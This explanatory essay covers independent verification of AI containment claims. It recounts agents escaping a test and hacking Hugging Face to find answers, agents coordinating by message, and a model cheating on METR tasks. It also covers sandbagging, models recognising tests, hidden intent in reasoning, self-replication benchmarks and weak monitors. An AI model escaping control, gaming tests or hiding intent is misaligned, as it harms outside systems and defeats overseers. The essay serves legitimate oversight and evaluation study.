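# Who Should Check AI Systems: Independent Evaluators, Government Institutes and Regulators

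## What has to be verified, and the terms used

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also tell the public how safe those models are. Verification means finding out whether those statements are true. Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing behind them still happens inside the companies. Legislators, researchers and the companies' own executives are now debating whether somebody else should do this testing, and with what powers.

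The claim to be verified is that an AI system cannot escape its developer's control and spread. A trained model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Uncontrolled proliferation means that an AI system has copied itself, or its weights have leaked, to computers that the developer does not control and cannot switch off. The measures against this are called controls: isolated test environments, monitoring, limits on what a model is permitted to do, security around the weights, and procedures for shutting a system down.

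### What happened in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test onto the internet. The test measured how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards off, in what OpenAI called a "highly isolated environment". Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the systems that process the platform's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. An outside investigation by two staff members of the evaluation nonprofit METR and a contractor for Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part, out of some 1,200 that had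 been exchanging messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart (TechCentral.ie, *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI, by its own timeline, noticed suspicious activity. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported from the company's own account that by 26 May models under test had reached the open internet and an internal team had seen it. OpenAI conceded that it could have responded earlier, and has since deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. Its July disclosure described a break-out and a theft of data but no copying of weights, which makes the incident a failure of controls and not uncontrolled proliferation as defined above.

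Other developers then looked through their own records. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, during tests that a contractor had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and that nobody had noticed at the time. Meta also disclosed an incident. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows about these events only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman has a stake in this argument because he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, but a later figure supports his case. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told state investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had reported 27 publicly. No court has tested the allegation, and IBTimes UK's *California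 Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that 80 losses of control are not 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. That may well be true, but it is hardly a reason to leave the checking to the labs.

### Four claims in one

A developer who says that a system cannot escape and spread is relying on some combination of four claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

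The simplest is that the model lacks the ability to break out, copy itself and keep running somewhere else. Testers can check this by setting the model such tasks, or pieces of them, and seeing how far it gets. A failure is evidence of inability only if the tester made a serious effort to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. This is why OpenAI had turned safeguards off in July, since testers learn little about whether a model can hack if it refuses to try. OpenAI concluded from the incident that hacking abilities which had looked theoretical do apply to real systems. No one can now credibly claim that models at that level are unable to get out of a test environment, although getting out is only the first step towards copying themselves and running elsewhere.

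Even when a model is able to do something, its developer can claim that it does not tend to try. The evidence for this claim is how often the model shows the behaviour across many situations. Gray Swan, a startup that pays for its own public tests, measures how often models resort to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a gap in the test without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates ranging from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A particular weakness of such tests is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

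The July incident also shows how easily a tester could look for the wrong tendency. OpenAI wrote that all the evidence pointed to a narrow pursuit of the test answers, and it found no sign that the agents sought freedom for its own sake. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal, which he called good news. But the attack on Hugging Face needed no long-term goal, so a claim that a model does not tend to escape also has to cover escape as a shortcut to completing an ordinary task.

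Checking the controls means examining the company rather than the model. A checker has to establish whether the test environment would hold, whether an alarm would sound and somebody would read it, and how long the agents would keep running in the meantime. This requires network settings, logs, records of past incidents and, ideally, drills with staged incidents. A company can detect a problem without stopping it promptly. California alleges that when another OpenAI agent left its test environment on 20 September, the company detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, a report that gave the controls a single mark would hide the fact that the monitoring worked and the shutdown did not.

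The remaining claim is that the model's weights are secure against theft, which the earlier claims do not cover. This claim can fail even if no AI system misbehaves, because a foreign intelligence service or a bribed employee could steal the weights, or a badly configured server could expose them. Even a model far too weak to escape on its own can be stolen. The evidence is standard in information security, such as who has access to the weights, how the company stores them, and what happens when hired testers try to steal them. The claim cannot hold for models whose developers publish the weights, because anyone may have a copy and no one can shut down every copy.

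Claims about ability, tendency and controls can partly substitute for each other. If a model cannot break out, it matters less whether the test environment could contain it. As models grow more able, more depends on the claims about tendency and controls, for which evidence is harder to get. None of these claims can substitute for the claim that the weights are secure.

### Evaluation, verification, audit

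People use the terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from universities, evaluation groups and policy institutes, distinguishes them. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party that gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that a company meets the applicable standards. It usually includes both evaluation and verification.

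A company's accounts are a fair comparison. Working out how much debt the company carries for each dollar it earns is an evaluation, while asking the bank whether the account holds the sum in the books is verification. In the annual audit, auditors do a good deal of both, compare the results with accounting standards, and sign an opinion.

The same comparison helps explain the terms for who does the checking. A company's own bookkeepers make a first-party check when they go over the ledger. A big customer makes a second-party check when it sends someone to look at the books for its own purposes before signing a long contract. An accounting firm with no stake in the answer makes a third-party check, which strangers can rely on. In AI, the developer's own safety team is the first party, a hospital or ministry that tests a model before buying it is the second, and a body that is neither developer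 nor customer is the third.

AI audits differ from financial audits in two ways. Accountants have settled standards, but evaluators told NPR that there are none for AI, even for how they should work with the companies or what their reports must contain. Financial accounts describe a year that has ended, while an AI system keeps changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about it may mislead within days or weeks. They also propose stating how far a reader should trust an audit, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At level one, the auditor takes much of what the company says as given, and at level four, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They put the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

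### Who might do the checking

What separates the candidates is mostly what each can do when a developer says no.

| Checker | Route to the evidence | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | The public product, or published weights | Can test and publish, from the outside only |
| Invited evaluator | A contract or agreement with the developer | Can walk away, or disclose how little access it had |
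| Government testing institute | An agreement with the developer | Cannot by itself compel access or forbid a release |
| Regulator | The law | Can demand information, give orders or impose penalties, depending on the statute |
| Licensed auditor | An engagement with the developer, under a state credential | Can withhold a favourable conclusion |

Gray Swan belongs in the first row because of its public tests. METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, belong in the second. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire. Some of the four groups' staff will be embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to some or all of what its employees see.

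The best-known government testing institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed, so a tester can be useful without legal force. Officials who can legally demand information may still not get it. California's attorney general, who is a law enforcement officer and not a specialist AI regulator, issued subpoenas to OpenAI. According to the complaint, as quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI sent back "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

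Licensed auditors hardly exist yet. California has passed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and another that creates a registry of evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* explains. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would license such organisations nationally.

### Competence and trust

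Two disputes run through the whole subject, and it is easy to answer one while thinking one has answered the other.

One is about who is competent to check. Mallen told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions from test results that hold beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that each step from a single model to a system to many interacting agents adds sources of variation: "It's a mess." July's incident involved many interacting agents. Freedman and Hadfield think that talent is not lacking, since evaluation groups, security firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise. I think both views can be right, because capable people may still lack settled methods. Methods are also more developed for some checks than for others. Security firms have long experience of trying to break into companies, which is useful for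 checking how well a model's weights are protected, but there is barely any comparable experience in checking a model's tendencies.

The other dispute is about who can be trusted to check. A developer knows its system best but also has the most to gain from a good result. An outsider who depends on the developer for access may soften its findings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new laws, says evaluators have told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter asking that developers not own or govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. OpenAI's November agreements drew criticism on related grounds. Mother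 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the visiting team and can choose which employees they speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

Barring everyone with ties to the developers would make checkers more independent, but it would also exclude the people who know how the systems work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that checkers need expertise, and so will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they check.

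## What tests of containment can and cannot show

Most checks of a claim that a model cannot escape begin by testing the model itself. Releasing it to see whether it spreads would be reckless, so testers usually divide the process into smaller tasks and have the model attempt them in a closed environment. The results are useful but need careful interpretation, especially when the model does not complete the tasks.

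### Testing whether a model can copy itself

RepliBench, for example, is a set of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in 2025. To copy itself and keep operating without help, a model would have to obtain its own weights and computing power, get a copy running there, and keep the copy running. The institute wrote 20 evaluations to test these abilities. In one task, the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. In another, it has to pass the identity checks that a financial service requires of new customers.

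Testers connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. They give it a task, leave it to work, and record whether it succeeds. The institute normally runs each task ten times per model, scores the task by the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores across tasks. To use the result in a decision, somebody has to compare it with a threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has promised extra precautions or a delay. The institute published its scores as a trend, without a pass mark.

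The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reports that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and that two models had passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. The strongest models were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at getting a copy running and keeping it there. The institute cautioned that its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and that a model would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. It judged that models were then unlikely to manage this in real conditions.

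A model's chance of escape can be much lower or higher than its score on the separate stages. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, and the stages are independent. Its chance of passing all four in one attempt is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. If it can start again after every failure, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is about 75 per cent. Which figure is relevant depends on whether a failed attempt sets off an alarm and somebody stops the model, so even a test of ability is hard to interpret without knowing something about the controls. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a fixed number of attempts, but warns that these limits hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

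More recent work has tested the steps together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, reports that three models with published weights copied themselves in full onto vulnerable servers, and that the copies then did the same. The researchers believe this is the first such demonstration. One success refutes the claim that these models cannot copy themselves, but it does not show how they would fare against well-defended computers with people watching. Failures are much weaker evidence, because no number of them can prove that a model will never succeed.

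### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer tests a model 300 times and it never escapes. The true rate of escape may be zero, or it may be low enough for 300 runs to have missed it. If the model escapes with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the escape rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

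For 300 clean runs the bound is 1 per cent. At that rate, 100,000 runs in actual use would produce about 1,000 escapes. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The rule is a little crude for very small numbers of runs, but an exact calculation for ten runs, the institute's usual number, gives a bound of 26 per cent, so a model that failed a RepliBench task ten times out of ten could still have a one-in-four chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

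Many public safety tests are too small to detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same statistics to standard collections of test prompts. If a model passes a test of 520 prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57 per cent. For 2,100 prompts, the largest collection in the review, the upper limit is 0.14 per cent. According to the paper, a model that produces something harmful once in a thousand prompts would have a 73 per cent chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts.

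All of this requires a count, and developers count in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines some of their reported zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a Google report on Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task's complexity. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the formula. A bare "0 per cent" is worse, because without a denominator a reader cannot tell whether it means no failures or a small rate rounded down.

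The formula also requires the runs to be independent. Three hundred attempts at one task mostly provide evidence about that task. Agents that work together may also not fail independently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages, so a way out that one of them found was potentially available to the rest. A bound from 300 runs with a single agent is almost useless for a group like that.

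### When the test differs from real use

The bound applies only to the conditions of the test, however many runs there are, and testers may not have drawn out the most that the model can do. The UK institute acknowledges that it often cannot retrain the models it tests, does not give them as much computing power as it could, and does not always build a custom scaffold for them. Two weeks of concentrated work on a scaffold raised one model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model, and anyone who obtains a model after its release has much longer than two weeks to work on it.

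A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute found that models can do this convincingly when told to. It then ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about an intention to underperform. This is mildly reassuring, but the institute's detection methods became less accurate with a larger model and a more complex task, possibly because deliberate failures and honest mistakes can look alike.

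Unrealistic test settings can make a model seem more or less capable than it is. Real companies have defences and staff who may notice an intruder, so a model that succeeds in a simplified test might fail outside it. But the internet also has a vast number of badly protected computers, and a model that has already escaped needs to find only a few of them. Failure against one simulated target therefore doesn't show how a model would do with thousands to choose from.

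Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge would get 1. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

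Li and colleagues measured only whether models can pick out a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. Models do sometimes mention it themselves, and Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting remarks gives only a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects scrutiny, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

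The best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes results comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) summarises. The researchers saw more covert behaviour when they suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests for models that control robots, gives more mixed evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others, yet the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer but that the test probably required it to pour, and it poured. On balance, tests are more likely to make models look too safe than too dangerous, but these studies offer no standard correction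 that a checker could apply.

### When the model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, caused a different problem because it often exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR's best-known measure of ability, the 50 per cent time horizon, is based on coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

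| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An evaluator who counts a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while one who counts it as a success assumes that it could have, or that the method does not matter. Excluding cheating runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. There were already few long tasks, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more.

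METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The measurement had been more useful seven months earlier, when a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was one of METR's reasons for judging that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, added little risk of "rogue replication".

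Under METR's standard method, a model that breaks the rules of a task gets a lower score for ability. The lower score looks reassuring, but the rule-breaking matters for containment. OpenAI's agents were breaking the rules to get at the answers when they attacked Hugging Face. A checker should therefore report cheating as a finding about the model's tendencies, regardless of how it affects the score.

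### What needs evidence from inside the company

An outsider with the model, skilled staff and enough computing power can do much of the ability testing without the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 that involved neither company. Help from the developer still makes the results more credible. For Sol, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version of the model and access to its raw written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the scores were not misleading.

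Outsiders can also test tendencies. One scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives a model the ordinary job of keeping a service available as demand changes, and the testers look for self-replication. But testers can only write scenarios for situations they have thought of, and rare behaviour is more likely to turn up in the huge volume of everyday work that agents do, much of it inside the companies that built them. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about their internal agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the resulting report includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. To find out why such incidents happen, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse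 their training data.

Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If testers see much less misbehaviour in a later model, training may have made the model better behaved or better at avoiding detection, and the two would look the same from outside. To tell them apart, a checker has to know how the company trained the model, and in particular whether it penalised bad intentions that appeared in the model's reasoning, since such penalties can teach a model to hide them. METR considers this impossible to validate in a traditional evaluation before release, because it requires deep access to internal systems.

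Controls are even harder for outsiders to test. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March and also found weaknesses. Testing through the companies' public products could not have revealed these weaknesses.

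METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* groups these kinds of evidence under means (what the agents inside the four companies could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. An outsider with access only to the public models could have tried to assess means, but would have had to guess at much of the rest.

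### Safety cases

A developer can set all of this out in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long used safety cases. For containment, the main claim might be that a particular model will not copy itself to computers outside the company's control while the company's staff use it over the next six months. To support this claim, the developer would argue that the model is unable to do so, that it does not tend to try, and that the controls would stop it in time. The evidence for each argument would come from test results, incident records and reports of drills.

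With several lines of argument, the main claim can survive if one of them is wrong. If each of the three has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and these chances are independent, all three will be wrong only one time in a thousand. But the chances may well not be independent. A model that recognises tests could hide an ability in one test and a tendency in another, and a model that is very good at hacking is more able both to escape and to interfere with the monitoring. In the extreme case, where a single weakness defeats all three lines, the chance that all three are wrong is one in ten. A developer who multiplies the probabilities together therefore needs to justify treating them as independent, which is the hardest part of the case.

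Anthropic has published arguments close to this form about the wider risk that its models act against human intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models substantially contributing to a later catastrophe by acting this way. Anthropic released the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR. METR (2026) also reviewed the argument in Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6, using public evidence, including METR's own measurement of the model's time horizon, and non-public evidence from Anthropic.

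Anyone who can read a safety case can challenge parts of it. The main claim may be too narrow. For instance, Anthropic's pilot report covered deployed models, but an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The argument may also omit a route to disaster, such as a model escaping because that is a quicker way to finish an ordinary task. Or the evidence may be too weak for the conclusion, as when a developer concludes from 300 clean runs that a model "does not escape".

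Other objections can be checked only with access to the company. Readers of a redacted report have to take on trust that the tests happened as described, that someone tried hard to make the model fail, and that the monitoring was switched on. An outside review can reassure them only to the extent that the published report matches the version the reviewer saw. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report and then a second version, received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the second version, and promised to update its review if the published text contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

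## How much an outsider is allowed to see

Most people who test AI models from outside see no more of them than a customer does. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice as of December 2025, found that only a few evaluators got early or privileged access. Developers have reasons to limit access, since deeper access exposes trade secrets and takes up their staff's time. But what evaluators can see determines which of the four claims they can check: ability, tendency, controls and the security of the weights.

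### Testing without permission

A customer can give a model a task and read the answer. Evaluators call this black-box access, because they see the input and the output but nothing in between. It is enough to prove that a model has an ability, and it sometimes exposes a bad tendency. It also needs no agreement with the developer, and METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without one. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, publish the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can run those models on their own computers, look inside them and retrain them. Outsiders still cannot see how either company supervises the agents that its own staff use.

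Outsiders can occasionally disprove a claim that a model's weights are secure, but they can never confirm one. At an October 2024 workshop summarised by the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, Nicholas Carlini, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described attacks that steal parts of a language model in commercial use.

A developer's terms of service can forbid the requests that outside researchers need to make to test a model. To find out whether a model would help someone break into a server, a researcher has to ask it to, and that request looks the same as an attacker's. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) argues that such terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith research because researchers fear lawsuits or losing their accounts. It calls on developers to offer a safe harbour that protects researchers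 from both.

Software security has had such protections for years, along with a procedure for reporting flaws. A researcher who finds a hole in a program typically tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Carlini, who started out testing software, told the workshop that he had nothing comparable for AI, so he writes a paper and posts it online. When a flaw in one model affects every company that has built a product on it, it is unclear whom to tell. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework for "coordinated flaw disclosures", which adapts the software procedure and adds a process for adjudication. AI probably needs adjudication more than software does, since a model's behaviour varies from run to run and a developer may deny that one bad answer in a thousand is a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, proposed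 standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects.

Developers worry that people would use a safe harbour as cover for misuse. Someone who wants a model's help with hacking could claim to be a researcher, and might get it before anyone checked. The worry is reasonable, but it applies mainly to blanket immunity. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which would protect only those who follow established best practices and would not leave a gap in liability. A safe harbour also need not require developers to fulfil dangerous requests. They could keep their filters on and agree only not to sue or ban people who probe them in good faith.

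Outside researchers still seem to have little legal protection. According to Freedom to Tinker's account of the 2024 workshop, software security had legal protections that general-purpose AI did not, and Brundage and colleagues were still urging legislators and developers to create them in January 2026. A researcher without an agreement therefore depends largely on each developer's terms and goodwill. Published weights are the main exception in practice, since a developer cannot suspend access to a file the researcher already has.

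### A model without its safeguards

A developer can keep refusals from hiding what a model can do by giving evaluators a version trained not to refuse, or by switching off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block certain requests and answers. Brundage and colleagues consider such versions necessary for estimating the most harm a system could do if its safeguards failed. This access lets an evaluator properly test the claim about ability, within the limits of elicitation. It helps less with the claim about tendency because a model without safeguards may behave differently from the one people use, so evaluators need both versions.

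Lowering the safeguards also creates a hazard. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. It attributed the incidents to test configurations, controls and the growing capabilities of its models together. An outsider who receives such a model has to contain it as well as test it, so somebody should also check the controls in the outsider's test environment.

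Evaluators also need more than the model itself. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to test the exploitation of serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. An AI company told him that its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet, which is not reassuring after the attack on Hugging Face.

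### Reasoning and internals

Evaluators can test a model on only a tiny fraction of the inputs it may encounter in use. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access (access to the model's weights and the computations it performs with them). This access lets evaluators calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards failure, rather than guess. They can also retrain the model to bring out abilities that prompts have not revealed. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see material such as documentation, training data and internal test results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argue that evaluators must understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks.

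Evaluation awareness has strengthened this argument, as Apollo Research (2026) points out in its case for white-box access. Even without the weights, evaluators can learn something if the developer lets them read the model's raw reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. All four companies in METR's exercise of February and March 2026 shared raw reasoning from their most capable internal models. This is mainly evidence about tendency, but it can also support a claim about ability by showing that a model tried and failed. Neither kind of access is conclusive, because the text may omit the model's real reasons, and researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside the model.

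White-box access may also weaken the claim that the weights are secure, because a thief has one more place to steal them from if an evaluator holds a copy. Evaluators are already targets. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

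Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them could prepare the next model for them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore treat protecting both sides as a single problem. Brundage and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic and the UK institute used PySyft, a software framework, to run evaluations in secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that shield each party's material from the other. The trials involved only small systems that were not in commercial use. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a more recent pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for hacking tests and for evaluations by government bodies. If such methods work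 on the largest models, developers will find it much harder to refuse deep access on security grounds.

### Why the final version comes too late

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints. Outsiders have usually tested the last one, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development and no test of a final checkpoint could have caught them. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, had told Axios in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before they are released.

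The incident supports Apollo's argument about timing, since models under test had reached the open internet weeks before the attack. But outsiders may not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own staff had seen the models do this and the attack still happened. Outsiders would have helped only if they had recognised the danger and been able to make somebody act on it. Apollo also stood to gain from its argument, because it does embedded evaluation, and OpenAI signed it up for a pilot two months later.

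Training records can reveal causes that a finished model hides. If training rewarded a model for exploiting a flaw in its tasks, the records may show this even when later training has suppressed the visible habit. Earlier checkpoints allow an evaluator to find out when a behaviour first appeared and what changed at that point. Both are evidence about tendency. In its pilot at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes from the two organisations' announcements, Apollo will assess four statements about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions:

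- Training did not give models an incentive for it.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An outsider with only the final checkpoint could make a start on the second statement and would have little evidence for the others.

Apollo Research concedes that a developer understands its own training runs far better than any outsider could, but argues that studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, takes different skills from building models. Specialists could develop those skills by working at several companies, though Apollo adds that this works only if outside reviews of training become normal practice rather than a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative developer.

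Evaluators can test models earlier without a permanent presence at the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has suggested testing when a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks during training or deployment, and again after significant changes, such as adding web search. This would cost less than embedding a team, but the developer would have to announce when a model in training had passed the previous best. Evaluators would still need to test the final checkpoint, because a model can change between an early test and its release.

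### Logs, incidents and staff

An evaluator can learn almost nothing about the alarms around a model by questioning it, so they need the company's own logs and incident records to check the claim about controls. Brundage and colleagues add compute accounting, a record of how a company uses its computing power, because it can reveal models the company has not disclosed.

Without such records, an evaluator can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. An evaluator who had tested only OpenAI's public models in June 2026 would have missed the model that did most of the work in July.

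A similar mistake can happen with security, because a company may protect its public service well but leave the systems that store its weights comparatively exposed. An outsider can therefore check the claim that the weights are secure only with access to those systems. Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI companies that have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and think there are probably similar cases the public does not know about.

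Outsiders also need people to explain the records, because a written procedure may differ from what people do. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's approach to investigating incidents also includes interviewing employees, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

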